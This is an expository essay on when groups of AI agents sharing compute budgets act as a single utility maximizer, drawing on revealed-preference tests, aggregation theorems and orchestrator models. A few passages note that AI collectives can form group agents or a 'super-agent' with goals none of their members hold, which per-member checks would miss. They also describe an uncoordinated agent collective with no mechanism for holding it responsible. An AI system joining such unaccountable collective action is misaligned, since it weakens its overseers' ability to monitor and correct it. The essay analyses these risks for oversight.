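# When Collections of AI Agents Behave Like One Coherent Maximizer

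## What it means for a group to act as one maximizer

A collection of AI agents is any set of agents whose joint behavior is being studied, whether a designer assembled them or they merely run side by side. Economists often describe a household, a firm or a country as if it were a single decision-maker, and researchers now ask whether the same description suits groups of AI systems. This decision-maker is a maximizer, which means it has one fixed utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and picks the available option with the highest number. A collection is coherent when one fixed utility function could explain its choices. But Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can pass every test of coherence while its beliefs and goals are both terrible.

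Suppose five language models answer the same question and the user receives the majority answer. This is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or samples using a fixed rule. Saying that the ensemble "wants" answer A over answer B can only be a claim about the vote. It means that across many sets of possible answers, the winners are consistent with a single ranking.

Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results, splits a research task among a dozen workers. Saying that the group "wants the work done cheaply" would mean that when one kind of worker becomes more expensive, the whole group shifts its spending in a way that a single trade-off between cost and quality explains. The orchestrator's instructions are a clue to that trade-off, but the workers' own instructions and habits can also affect it.

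Thousands of instances of one model are the hardest case to picture as a unit. Each instance is a running copy with its own prompt, context and task. One books flights while another repairs code, and they have no joint decision to make. Saying that the group "wants X" has to refer to some total, such as the computing time all the instances buy in a day and how that total changes with the price. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a coordinated collection, and suggests that advanced agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members.

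### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between two options, as when the orchestrator prefers a fast report to a cheap one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for representing preferences with numbers. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or counting them as equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks a fast report above a cheap one and a cheap one above a long one, it also ranks the fast one above the long one. For a finite set of options, a utility function that matches the preferences exists exactly when both conditions hold. It could assign 3 to the fast report, 2 to the cheap one and 1 to the long one. Scores of 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because only the order matters.

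A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices between risky options. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This probability-weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximizer chooses the lottery with the largest sum. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, which is a problem for groups. Two travelers with identical utilities may differ enormously in how much they care, and their separate choices don't show how to add one's utility to the other's.

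How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, an agent that must pick satisfies completeness automatically, since it will pick something. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, an agent may not have one. Philosophers disagree about whether such incomplete preferences are irrational, and *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the argument that sufficiently advanced agents must end up as expected-utility maximizers.

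### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent without it will pay to end up back where it started. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate with three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

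A candidate who sees the whole sequence coming would stop after the first swap, because accepting B would lead to paying for A, and the candidate prefers C to A minus the fees. The simple version therefore works only on short-sighted candidates. Gustafsson repairs it by moving the payment to the start. The dean first offers to let the candidate pay a small fee and keep A for good. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for good, and if the candidate refuses that too, the last choice is between C and A. A candidate who reasons backward sees that they would take C at the last step. That makes the middle step a choice between B and C, where they would take B, so the opening offer is a choice between B and A minus the fee. The candidate prefers the latter, so looking ahead leads them to pay for a contract they already have.

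When the buyer is a group of agents, the relevant preferences are the ones its joint choices express. Those preferences may be intransitive even if each member's own ranking is transitive.

### Reading a utility function off choices

Observers can rarely inspect how a collection ranks its options, but they have a log of what it chose and what else it could have afforded. Economists call the method for analyzing such logs revealed preference. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys it. When a maximizer buys one bundle of goods although another was cheaper, it reveals that it ranks the first above the second. Under the weak axiom, an agent that chooses one bundle when another is affordable never chooses the second when the first is affordable.

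Pairwise checks are not enough to show that a group acts as one maximizer. Suppose an orchestrator spends 8 credits a day on computing hours, web searches and human reviews, whose prices change daily.

| Day | Prices (computing, search, review) | Quantities bought | Cost of day 1's bundle | Cost of day 2's bundle | Cost of day 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
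| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

On day 1 the group could have bought day 2's bundle for 6 credits but chose day 1's instead. On day 2 it could not afford day 1's bundle, so there is no reversal. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the group's choices satisfy the weak axiom. But the group chose day 1's bundle over day 2's, day 2's over day 3's, and day 3's over day 1's, and no ranking can contain that loop. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops of any length. It forbids a chain of purchases in which the agent could have afforded the next bundle each time it bought one, and in which the first bundle was strictly cheaper than the last when the agent bought the last.

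Any agent that maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because a loop would force some bundle to score higher than itself. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. In the version Dziewulski and colleagues give, a finite log of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase in it. The proof builds the function. For each day t, with prices pₜ and purchase xₜ, one looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ (roughly, what an extra credit was worth that day) such that for every pair of days

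uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

GARP guarantees that such numbers exist. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all the days. No bundle the group could afford on day t has a higher utility than xₜ. Such a bundle costs no more than xₜ did, so the last term is zero or negative and the bundle's utility is at most uₜ, the utility of xₜ. Finding the numbers is a linear programming problem, so a computer can run the test on long logs, and economists have begun to run it on language models.

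Real logs usually violate GARP somewhere, so a pass-or-fail result is not very informative. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how severe the violations are. For a factor e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as passed over only if it cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the log satisfies this weakened GARP. In the table, every passed-over bundle cost 6 credits when the agent spent 8, so the violation disappears once e drops to 0.75, which is the index.

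Researchers disagree about how to interpret the index. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a shortfall from 1 as overspending, meaning that the agent pays more than it needs to for the utility it is after. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts this reading and shows that an agent with less stable preferences can get the better score. The index can also equal 1 even though GARP fails. This happens when one link of a loop holds with exact equality, so that the passed-over bundle cost the whole budget, because any e below 1 then breaks the link. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from continuous distributions removes this problem with probability one, provided that each choice depends only on that round's prices and income and uses up the whole budget. Random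 prices don't resolve Echenique's objection, so the index is a poor basis for ranking collections by coherence.

### Fit, prediction and welfare

People who call a collection one maximizer may be claiming any of three things.

The weakest is a claim about fit: some utility function explains the choices already on record. GARP tests this and only this.

A claim about prediction goes further, holding that the function will forecast choices under new conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) separates the economist's task of identifying whether data are consistent with utility maximization from the task of estimating the utility to make predictions. A function that fits the log may still predict badly, because many functions fit the same log. Suppose a group with 10 credits buys 5 computing hours and 5 searches when each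 costs 1. This fits a group that values only matched pairs, but it also fits one that always splits its spending evenly. If the price of computing doubles, the first group would buy 3⅓ of each, while the second would buy 2½ hours and 5 searches. Unlike a single agent's choices, a collection's choices can also change at constant prices because its membership or the division of its budget has changed.

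Another claim, about welfare, is that the function reflects what the members want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat 2026) simulates a case where this fails, based on a standard step in training language models in which developers fit one reward function to pooled comparisons from many people. In the simulation, 60% of the voters value two features equally, and the other 40% want less of the first feature and are indifferent to the second. One option has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second than another. Everyone prefers it, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. The fitted function still ranks it lower, because bigger disagreements over other options have pushed the weight on the first feature to more than twice the weight on the second. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, this happened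 in all thirty runs. A different way of combining the same votes, which forbids overruling a unanimous group, never made the error, so a single ranking that respects unanimity was possible and the fault lies with the fitting method.

### When everything counts as a maximizer

Even the claim that an agent's choices fit a utility function is trivial unless the function is restricted. A constant function gives every option the same score, so any choice is a best choice. Dziewulski and colleagues note that such a function fits every possible dataset.

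A utility function over whole histories causes the same problem less visibly. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the agent takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximizes U at every step, whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximizes the utility of twitching in exactly that way. Similarly, one could give the complete activity log of ten thousand instances a score of 1 and every other log a 0, then claim that the instances share a goal. Loops in preference can also be removed by redescribing the outcomes. Gustafsson considers a candidate who distinguishes contract A from "A when I could have kept A for free". If outcomes are distinguished that finely, no sequence of choices is ever inconsistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if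 a rational agent may care about the difference.

The claim becomes testable if the observer defines the outcomes before looking at the choices and requires a single utility function over them that is never satiated. Non-satiation means that near any bundle there is another that the agent strictly prefers, which rules out a constant function. Defining the outcomes in advance rules out functions that reward the act of choosing itself. The choices in the table above are incoherent only if a review on day 1 counts as the same good as a review on day 3. That assumption may be wrong if a deadline fell on day 3, and the observer should have said so beforehand. Andrews similarly advises giving a language model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within the batch, since it is not obvious that answers given in different roles should agree.

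The log must also include budgets that could have exposed a conflict. A single purchase always satisfies GARP, but under stronger assumptions about the utility function, even one purchase can be inconsistent with maximization. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, two states of the world are equally likely. A claim paying 1 in the first state costs 2, and a claim paying 1 in the second costs 1. A buyer with 2 to spend takes one unit of the first claim. The same money would have bought two units of the second claim, which offer the same chance of a larger payout, so no utility function that assigns higher value to better odds of more money can explain the purchase.

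### Forecasts, bargains and blame

Whether a collection of AI agents acts as one maximizer affects how far an overseer can treat it as a unit, most clearly when forecasting its behavior. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has alone. Checking the members one by one would then miss the danger. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and see a goal behind every joint movement. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that copies of one agent can make correlated errors that do not average out. When many copies fail together, they may appear to be following a plan.

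Bargaining requires a partner with a consistent ranking of the possible deals. If a collection of agents jointly prefers deal A to B, B to C, and C to A, it will always prefer another deal to the one it has accepted, and the other side can charge it for each switch.

Responsibility depends less on coherence. Courts fine corporations without testing whether their choices satisfy GARP. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses the corporation as its model of a collective that is legally an agent, but notes that collective moral responsibility is still disputed. Hadfield and Koh describe two legal routes for AI agents. A human or a firm could register each agent and answer for what it does, or the law could make the agent a person that holds assets a court can seize. Both routes require a definite entity to register or sue. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes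 a collective of AI agents that coordinated through a message board. It had no stable definition, no unified decision procedure and no mechanism for holding it responsible. One agent was a major coordinator, but it was not the author of the joint project, and blaming it as the leader would have missed most of what drove the group.

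## When separate budgets and goals add up to one objective

The simplest way to run many agents is to give each one a goal and a budget, post prices for whatever it can buy or sell, and let it act alone. The budget can be money or compute, such as credits for time on a shared cluster. Economists have worked out when the sum of the agents' choices is one that a single maximizer would have chosen. The answer depends mostly on wealth effects, which are changes in what an agent chooses when its budget changes but prices do not.

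### Producers always add up

Suppose an orchestrator pays 6 credits per finished report and lets two workers decide how many to write. Writing x reports costs worker A x²/2 credits in computing and worker B x² credits. Both are price takers, meaning they treat the 6-credit price as fixed and don't hold back work to raise it. Worker A's profit, 6x − x²/2, peaks at 18 credits with 6 reports, and worker B's, 6x − x², peaks at 9 credits with 3 reports.

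Suppose one planner owns both workers and wants 9 reports as cheaply as possible. The planner would shift work between them until their marginal costs were equal. A worker's marginal cost at x reports is x credits for A and 2x for B, so the split is again 6 and 3. The reports cost 27 credits and bring in 54, for a joint profit of 27, which is the sum of the workers' separate profits of 18 and 9. The planner would also choose 9 reports if free to set the total, because the cheapest way to produce Q reports costs Q²/3, and 6Q − Q²/3 is highest at Q = 9. At any other price p, the workers supply p and p/2, and their total of 3p/2 is again the planner's choice.

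*Firm and Market Supply*, a chapter of a microeconomics text, proves this for any number of firms and goods. A joint plan is the sum of one feasible plan from each firm, and at given prices its value is the sum of those plans' values. One firm's choice doesn't limit the others' choices, so the joint plan's value is highest exactly when each firm's own plan has the highest value it can.

This argument doesn't depend on budgets, as long as the workers can pay their costs up front. An extra 100 credits would not change which x maximizes 6x − x²/2, so worker A has no wealth effect. But if worker A had only 8 credits for computing, it could write just 4 reports, and moving credits to it would raise the group's output.

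The proof also assumes that no firm's production affects what another can do. Suppose that each report from worker A slows the shared cluster and adds 1 credit to worker B's costs. Worker A ignores this added cost and still writes 6 reports, so joint profit falls to 21. A planner would stop worker A at 5 reports, which would raise joint profit to 21.5. The workers' total supply still responds to prices as a single profit maximizer's would, but the profit they appear to maximize now differs from what the group earns.

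A group of producers can also lack a best plan. For example, one agent might be able to turn one computing credit into two search credits, while another can turn one search credit into two computing credits. The first agent's profit is limited only if computing costs at least twice as much as search, and the second's only if search costs at least twice as much as computing. No positive prices satisfy both conditions. Together the agents can create credits without limit, so no plan maximizes profit, whether one agent makes the decisions or two do.

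### When the split of the budget matters

Agents that spend a budget on things they value are consumers, and their totals are harder to explain. Suppose a coding agent always spends 80% of its budget on computing and 20% on web searches, while a research agent spends 20% on computing and 80% on searches. If c is the hours of computing and s is the number of searches, the coding agent's choices maximize c^0.8 · s^0.2 and the research agent's maximize c^0.2 · s^0.8.

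If the coder has 60 credits and the researcher has 40, they spend 48 + 8 = 56 credits on computing. If the budgets are 40 and 60, they spend 32 + 12 = 44. The total budget and the prices are the same in both cases, but total demand for computing differs.

After a small price change, the pair can no longer be described as a single agent that is indifferent between the two bundles. In the table below, computing becomes cheaper and searches become more expensive on the day the budgets swap.

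| Day | Budgets (coder, researcher) | Prices (computing, search) | Quantities bought | Cost of day 1's bundle | Cost of day 2's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 40 | 1, 1 | 56, 44 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 40, 60 | 0.9, 1.1 | 48.9, 50.9 | 98.8 | 100 |

On each day the pair spent 100 credits when the other day's bundle would have cost less. That violates the weak axiom, and no increasing utility function fits both choices. The pair also bought less computing when computing got cheaper. A scheduler had moved 20 credits from one agent to the other, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the group's goals had changed or that it had no goals.

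### Gorman's condition

The economist W. M. Gorman asked in 1953 when the split of the budget makes no difference. Take t credits from the researcher and give them to the coder. For the total to stay the same, the coder's purchases must rise by exactly as much as the researcher's fall, whatever budgets the two had at the start. The rise therefore can't depend on how much the coder already had, and it can't depend on which agent receives the credits. At given prices p, an extra credit must always buy the same bundle, b(p), for everyone. Agent i's demand with budget mᵢ then has the form

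xᵢ(p, mᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ.

The term aᵢ(p) can differ between agents, but b(p) must be the same for all of them. The demands then add up to Σaᵢ(p) + b(p)M, where M is the total budget, so total demand doesn't depend on how the budget is divided. The coder and the researcher fail the test because one spends 0.8 of each extra credit on computing and the other spends 0.2.

It remains to show that the total belongs to a maximizer. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, does this with indirect utility, the highest utility an agent can reach at given prices with a given budget. Suppose agent i's indirect utility is

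vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = Aᵢ(p) + B(p)mᵢ,

with the same B for all. A result called Roy's identity recovers demand from indirect utility: the amount bought of a good is −(∂v/∂p)/(∂v/∂m), where p is that good's price. Here it gives

xᵢ = −(∂Aᵢ/∂p)/B − [(∂B/∂p)/B]mᵢ,

which is Gorman's form. An imagined agent with indirect utility ΣAᵢ(p) + B(p)M has exactly the group's total demand, so it is a representative agent, a single maximizer whose choices equal the combined choices of the group.

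On these utility scales, the representative agent's utility equals the sum of the members' utilities, so it also measures their welfare. One more credit raises any member's utility by B(p), so moving credits between members never changes the sum. Economists call such an agent a normative representative agent.

Quasi-linear preferences are one way to meet the condition, but only while every agent can pay for what it wants. An agent with such preferences maximizes its unspent credits plus the value, in credits, of what it buys. Suppose that x hours of computing are now worth 10x − x²/2 credits to the coder and 10x − x² to the researcher, and that an hour costs 4. The coder buys 6 hours and the researcher buys 3, whether the budgets are 60 and 40 or 40 and 60. The pair behaves like one agent that values Q hours at 10Q − Q²/3 credits. But if the budgets are 90 and 10, the researcher can't afford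 the 12 credits for 3 hours and buys only 2½, so the total falls from 9 hours to 8½.

For AI agents, quasi-linearity is most plausible when unspent credits carry over and are worth the same in every agent's budget. If credits expire at midnight, an agent has a reason to spend everything it has, so a larger budget leads to larger purchases.

The condition also holds if all the agents have identical homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if doubling the budget at constant prices doubles every purchase. Many instances of one model would qualify if they all divided their budgets in the same proportions, but an instance that repairs code and one that books flights probably don't. If Gorman's condition has to hold for budgets all the way down to zero, identical homothetic preferences are the only case left, because an agent with no budget buys nothing and every aᵢ(p) must therefore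 be zero.

*The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) describes these two cases as essentially the only ones and proves a further impossibility result. The conditions can be slightly looser if budgets stay large enough. Each agent could then buy a fixed minimum first, perhaps 10 hours of computing for the coder and 2 for the researcher, as long as all of them divided the rest of their budgets in the same proportions.

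Gorman's condition is strict, and real consumers don't seem to come close to meeting it. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2012), in an early draft titled *Aggregation without the aggravation*, looked for representative consumers in a panel survey of households. They needed a considerable number of representative consumers, rather than one, to represent the sample. AI agents may be less varied than households, but agents with different tasks have an obvious reason to spend an extra credit differently.

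### Fixed shares rescue the pair

Gorman required total purchases to stay the same however a fixed total budget is divided. A much weaker condition is enough if the operator always gives the coder 60% of the credits and the researcher 40%. At any prices, the pair then spends 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the total on computing, as would a single agent maximizing c^0.56 · s^0.44. At the day 2 prices in the table, that agent would buy 62.2 hours of computing and 40 searches, so it now buys more computing when the price falls.

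Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved that this works whenever budgets are fixed and each agent maximizes a concave, continuous utility function that doubles when its bundle doubles. Homothetic preferences have utility functions of this kind. The agents' preferences can be as different as one likes. If agent i has a share βᵢ of the total budget, the group's utility for a bundle x is

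U(x) = the maximum of u₁(x₁)^β₁ · u₂(x₂)^β₂ · …,

taken over all ways of dividing x among the agents.

To see why, imagine a planner who maximizes this product and can hand out the total budget M freely. An agent with budget mᵢ reaches utility mᵢ/Eᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) is what one unit of utility costs that agent. The logarithm of the product is then

Σβᵢ ln mᵢ − Σβᵢ ln Eᵢ(p).

Prices appear only in the second sum, which the planner cannot change by reallocating budgets. The first sum is largest when mᵢ = βᵢM, which is the share each agent already has. So the planner would keep the same budgets at every price, and the agents separately buy what the planner would have chosen for them.

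The maximum in Eisenberg's formula can be hard to compute. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) gives a simpler method that uses cost functions. The logarithm of the group's cost of a unit of utility is the average of the members' logarithms, weighted by budget share. For the coder, that logarithm is 0.8 times the log price of computing plus 0.2 times the log price of a search. For the researcher, the two numbers are reversed. The group's coefficient on the log price of computing is therefore the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.56, as before.

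The group's utility function may describe none of its members. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which each agent cares about only one good. If an agent that buys only computing has 60% of the budget and an agent that buys only searches has 40%, the pair maximizes c^0.6 · s^0.4. The pair looks like a single agent that would give up some computing for enough searches, although neither member would make that trade.

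An agent that treats computing and searches as perfect substitutes spends its whole budget on whichever gives more value per credit, and switches abruptly when prices cross its threshold. A large group of such agents with different thresholds shifts its spending gradually. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that, with two goods, mixing such agents can produce any homothetic preference under which a higher price for one good moves spending toward the other.

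A few kinds of group behavior do reveal the members' preferences. If a group of agents with homothetic preferences buys two goods in strict proportion at all prices, such as one search for every hour of computing, then every member must do so too. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev call such preferences indecomposable, because no mixture of different preferences produces them. Preferences that treat goods as perfect substitutes, exchangeable at a constant rate, are also indecomposable. But a group that always spends 56% of its budget on computing could consist of identical agents, of the coder and the researcher, or of one agent that buys only computing with 56% of the budget and another that buys only the other good with 44%.

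Both of Eisenberg's assumptions are needed. He noted that without homogeneous utilities, one can easily construct groups with intransitive preferences. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev credit Michael Jerison with a 1984 converse showing that fixed incomes guarantee an aggregate consumer only if preferences are homothetic. Special cases such as quasi-linear agents with adequate budgets still have an aggregate consumer, but this is because they satisfy Gorman's condition.

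Fixed shares are a natural policy for an operator who hands out compute quotas, but less natural if agents earn their budgets. Suppose the coder gets its 60 credits by selling 60 hours of computing time and the researcher gets its 40 by selling 40 searches, each at a price of 1. If the price of computing doubles, the coder has 120 credits, or 75% of the total, and the pair now spends 65% of its combined budget on computing. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that almost any pattern of total demand is possible once prices change budgets in this way.

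### Weights that move

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases at which every agent has its best affordable bundle and demand does not exceed supply. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) showed that, when agents have increasing, concave utilities, such an equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of those utilities, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …, given the available resources and technology. This result seems to require neither homothetic preferences nor fixed shares, but it does not by itself prove that a market of agents has one objective.

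Each agent's weight depends on how much it values an extra credit. Agent i buys a good until the good's marginal utility equals its price times δᵢ, the utility the agent would get from one more credit. A planner maximizing the weighted sum would stop when αᵢ times the marginal utility equals a common price. The two rules agree if αᵢ = 1/δᵢ. Agents with large budgets usually gain little from another credit, so they get large weights. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper, the desires of those with the least need for goods count the most.

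Nobody can know these weights before finding the equilibrium. Negishi's proof starts with arbitrary weights, finds the planner's best allocation and the corresponding prices, and compares the cost of each agent's bundle with that agent's budget. It then raises the weight of agents whose bundles cost less than their budgets and lowers it for those whose bundles cost more. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment, and at those weights the planner's allocation is an equilibrium.

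The example of the coder and the researcher shows how far the weights can move. If we measure each agent's utility by the logarithm of its formula, an extra credit adds 1/mᵢ to its utility, so its Negishi weight equals its budget, mᵢ. Suppose the coder owns 100 hours of computing, the researcher owns 100 searches, and they trade. In equilibrium, an hour and a search have the same price, so the two agents have equal budgets and equal weights.

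Then the researcher receives another 100 hours of computing. If a search still costs 1 credit, an hour now costs 0.2. The coder's 100 hours are worth 20 credits, while the researcher has 120, so the weights have gone from 1:1 to 1:6. The coder lost influence because computing hours became cheaper, although its preferences and possessions stayed the same. A forecaster who had kept the equal weights would have predicted a price of 0.5 credits per hour, two and a half times the actual price.

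Negishi's result therefore describes each equilibrium separately. Each equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement (a change that makes some member better off and none worse off) is possible. But the weights can change from one situation to the next, so the weighted sum is not a fixed utility function, and an analyst can't use it to predict the next situation without first solving for the equilibrium. Eisenberg's case is the exception, because with logarithmic utilities and fixed budget shares, the Negishi weights equal the budget shares at any prices. Harsanyi's theorem on group choice under risk also yields a weighted sum, but its weights don't depend on a market.

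### An orchestrator as the only consumer

Agents whose budgets shift with prices can still act as one maximizer. Suppose the coder can use only computing and the researcher can use only searches, and an orchestrator divides 100 credits between them to make the smaller of the two quantities as large as possible. When both goods cost 1, the orchestrator gives each agent 50 credits. If the price of computing rises to 3, it gives the coder 75 and the researcher 25, so that each can buy 25 units. The pair still acts as one maximizer because the orchestrator changes the budgets to serve the same objective.

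Oyama proves the general version. Let W be any increasing, continuous function of the members' utilities, and suppose the orchestrator always divides the total budget to maximize W. The group's utility for a bundle is then the highest W that any division of that bundle could achieve. No affordable bundle has a higher group utility than the one the group buys. If one did, the orchestrator could have given the agents the money to buy their shares of it. Economists have long used this idea for households whose members pool their income.

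*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) builds in the single objective more directly. It models each language-model agent as a firm that produces a path of performance measures, such as quality and latency, over time. The orchestrator chooses the routing policy that maximizes a welfare function W covering quality, latency and cost. A routing policy gives the probability that a task takes each possible route through the network of agents. In equilibrium, each agent maximizes its profit, the orchestrator maximizes W within its budget, and every agent supplies what the orchestrator demands.

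In this model the orchestrator is the only consumer, and its budget is the sum of all the agents' profits. An agent that becomes more profitable doesn't get to spend more, so money can't move between members with different tastes. The agents are producers, which add up to one objective anyway, and that objective serves W because W is the only utility function in the model. The paper's theorem that every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal also comes from this setup, because its Pareto criterion includes only the orchestrator's welfare and the agents' profits, which are the orchestrator's budget.

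The existence proof also has gaps. Garnier looks for an equilibrium as a resting point of a process that repeatedly adjusts production, prices and routing. But the production step moves each agent's output toward demand regardless of prices. If a single agent can produce anything from 0 to 10 units and faces a demand of 4, the process comes to rest at 4, although at any positive price the agent would earn more by producing 10. The routing step spreads tasks across paths according to scores based on the agents' revenues, and W doesn't appear in it. A resting point therefore need not be an equilibrium as the paper defines it.

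The argument that the orchestrator spends its whole budget is also unsound. It assumes that every routing policy has a better one nearby, but a continuous welfare function over a finite list of routing probabilities always has a best policy. These problems don't affect the producer theorem. If price-taking agents do maximize profit and one orchestrator spends all the proceeds, the single objective follows without Garnier's process.

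Real orchestrated systems may not meet those conditions. The model assumes that each agent's feasible outputs do not depend on the other agents' choices, but in a pipeline, the quality a checking agent can reach depends on the draft it receives. The same kind of dependence lowered the two report-writing workers' joint profit. Pricing drafts as separate goods could restore the result if the price reflected everything about a draft that affects the next agent's work.

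Garnier leaves open how to treat agents with their own objectives and suggests that they would require game theory. Such agents would matter even if they never behaved strategically. If an operator let the coder and the researcher keep their earnings and spend them on their own tasks, the economy would have three consumers, and every price change would shift budgets among them.

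## Why consistent agents can add up to inconsistent demand

Fixed budget shares make total demand coherent when every member's preferences are homothetic. Without that condition, the combined demand of two consistent agents can violate the weak axiom even if their budgets are equal and constant. Suppose a coder and a researcher each get 12 credits a day. The coder's first priority is about five hours of computing, and the researcher's is about five web searches.

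| Day | Prices (computing, search) | Coder buys | Researcher buys | Total | Cost of total | Cost of the other day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 5.5, 1 | 3.5, 5 | 9, 6 | 24 | 21 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 3.5 | 1, 5.5 | 6, 9 | 24 | 21 |

On day 2 the coder could have bought its day 1 bundle for 7.5 credits, so its choice shows that it prefers the day 2 bundle. On day 1 the day 2 bundle would have cost 13.5 credits, more than the coder had, so the two choices don't contradict each other. The researcher's figures are the same with the days swapped. Both agents obey the weak axiom, and each agent's choices can be explained by a utility function.

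The pair's total purchases are inconsistent because each day they spent 24 credits when the other day's total would have cost 21. The efficiency index is 21/24 = 0.875.

The cause is a wealth effect. When computing gets cheap, the coder could buy its old bundle and have 4.5 credits left over. It spends those credits, and a little more, on searches, which have just become expensive. On day 1 the researcher is the one with spare credits, and it spends them on computing, which is expensive that day. So the pair buys 9 hours of computing when an hour costs 2 credits and only 6 when it costs 1.

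### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

In the 1970s, economists worked out how strange total demand can get when agents trade goods they own. Agent i starts with an endowment ωᵢ, so at prices p its budget is p · ωᵢ. Its excess demand is what it chooses minus what it owns, and the group's excess demand Z(p) is the sum of the agents' excess demands.

Some properties of individual demand do carry over to the sum. Z is continuous if each agent's demand is. It is also homogeneous, meaning that Z(λp) = Z(p) for any λ > 0. Doubling all prices, for example, doubles both the cost of every bundle and the value of every endowment, so no agent's options change. Z also satisfies Walras's law, p · Z(p) = 0, because each agent spends exactly what its endowment is worth. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) proves a weak form, p · Z(p) ≤ 0, which holds even if agents leave money unspent.

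The theorem is that total excess demand need not have any properties beyond continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law. For n goods and any ε > 0, let Z be any function with these three properties on prices between ε and 1/ε. Then there are n agents, each with an endowment and a continuous, increasing utility function that favors mixed bundles over extreme ones, whose excess demands add up to exactly Z at all those prices. The same is true for any number of agents greater than n.

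Castro and Gothen (2025) point out in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* that the theorem fails if the limits on prices are removed and the domain includes every positive price. Under standard assumptions, when one good's price falls toward zero and the others stay fixed, excess demand for that good must grow without bound while excess demand for the rest stays bounded. An arbitrary function need not behave this way. But ε can be as small as one likes, so the restriction only excludes prices at which some good is nearly free.

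Three economists reached this result in steps. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that over a region of prices any polynomial can be the excess demand for one particular good. Tohmé (2006) describes the later steps in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*. Sonnenschein conjectured in 1973 that the three properties were the only ones, but his construction needed more agents as the degree of the polynomial increased. Mantel's 1974 proof covered smooth functions that satisfy a mild condition on their derivatives, and needed at most 2n agents. Later that year Debreu extended the proof to all continuous functions and reduced the number of agents to n.

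### Why it holds

Consistency restricts the direction of an agent's trades much more than their size. An agent can afford a net trade z at prices p exactly when p · z ≤ 0, and multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change the sign of p · z. So if an agent's trades pass every revealed-preference comparison, they still pass after each trade is multiplied by a positive factor μ(p) that varies with prices. Castro and Gothen show that the rescaled trades are also the choices of a utility maximizer, as long as μ(p) stays between two positive bounds.

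Now take three goods (computing, searches and reviews), all priced at 1, and three agents. Each owns 3 units of a different good and splits its budget equally, so it sells 2 units of its own good and buys 1 of each of the others. The trades are

(−2, 1, 1), (1, −2, 1) and (1, 1, −2).

To make the group buy 3 hours of computing and sell 3 searches, we can multiply the first agent's trade by 1, the second's by 3 and the third's by 2. The trades then add up to (3, −3, 0). We can produce any other trade worth zero at these prices the same way, and we can choose new factors for every other set of prices, as long as the agents' endowments are large enough to cover their sales.

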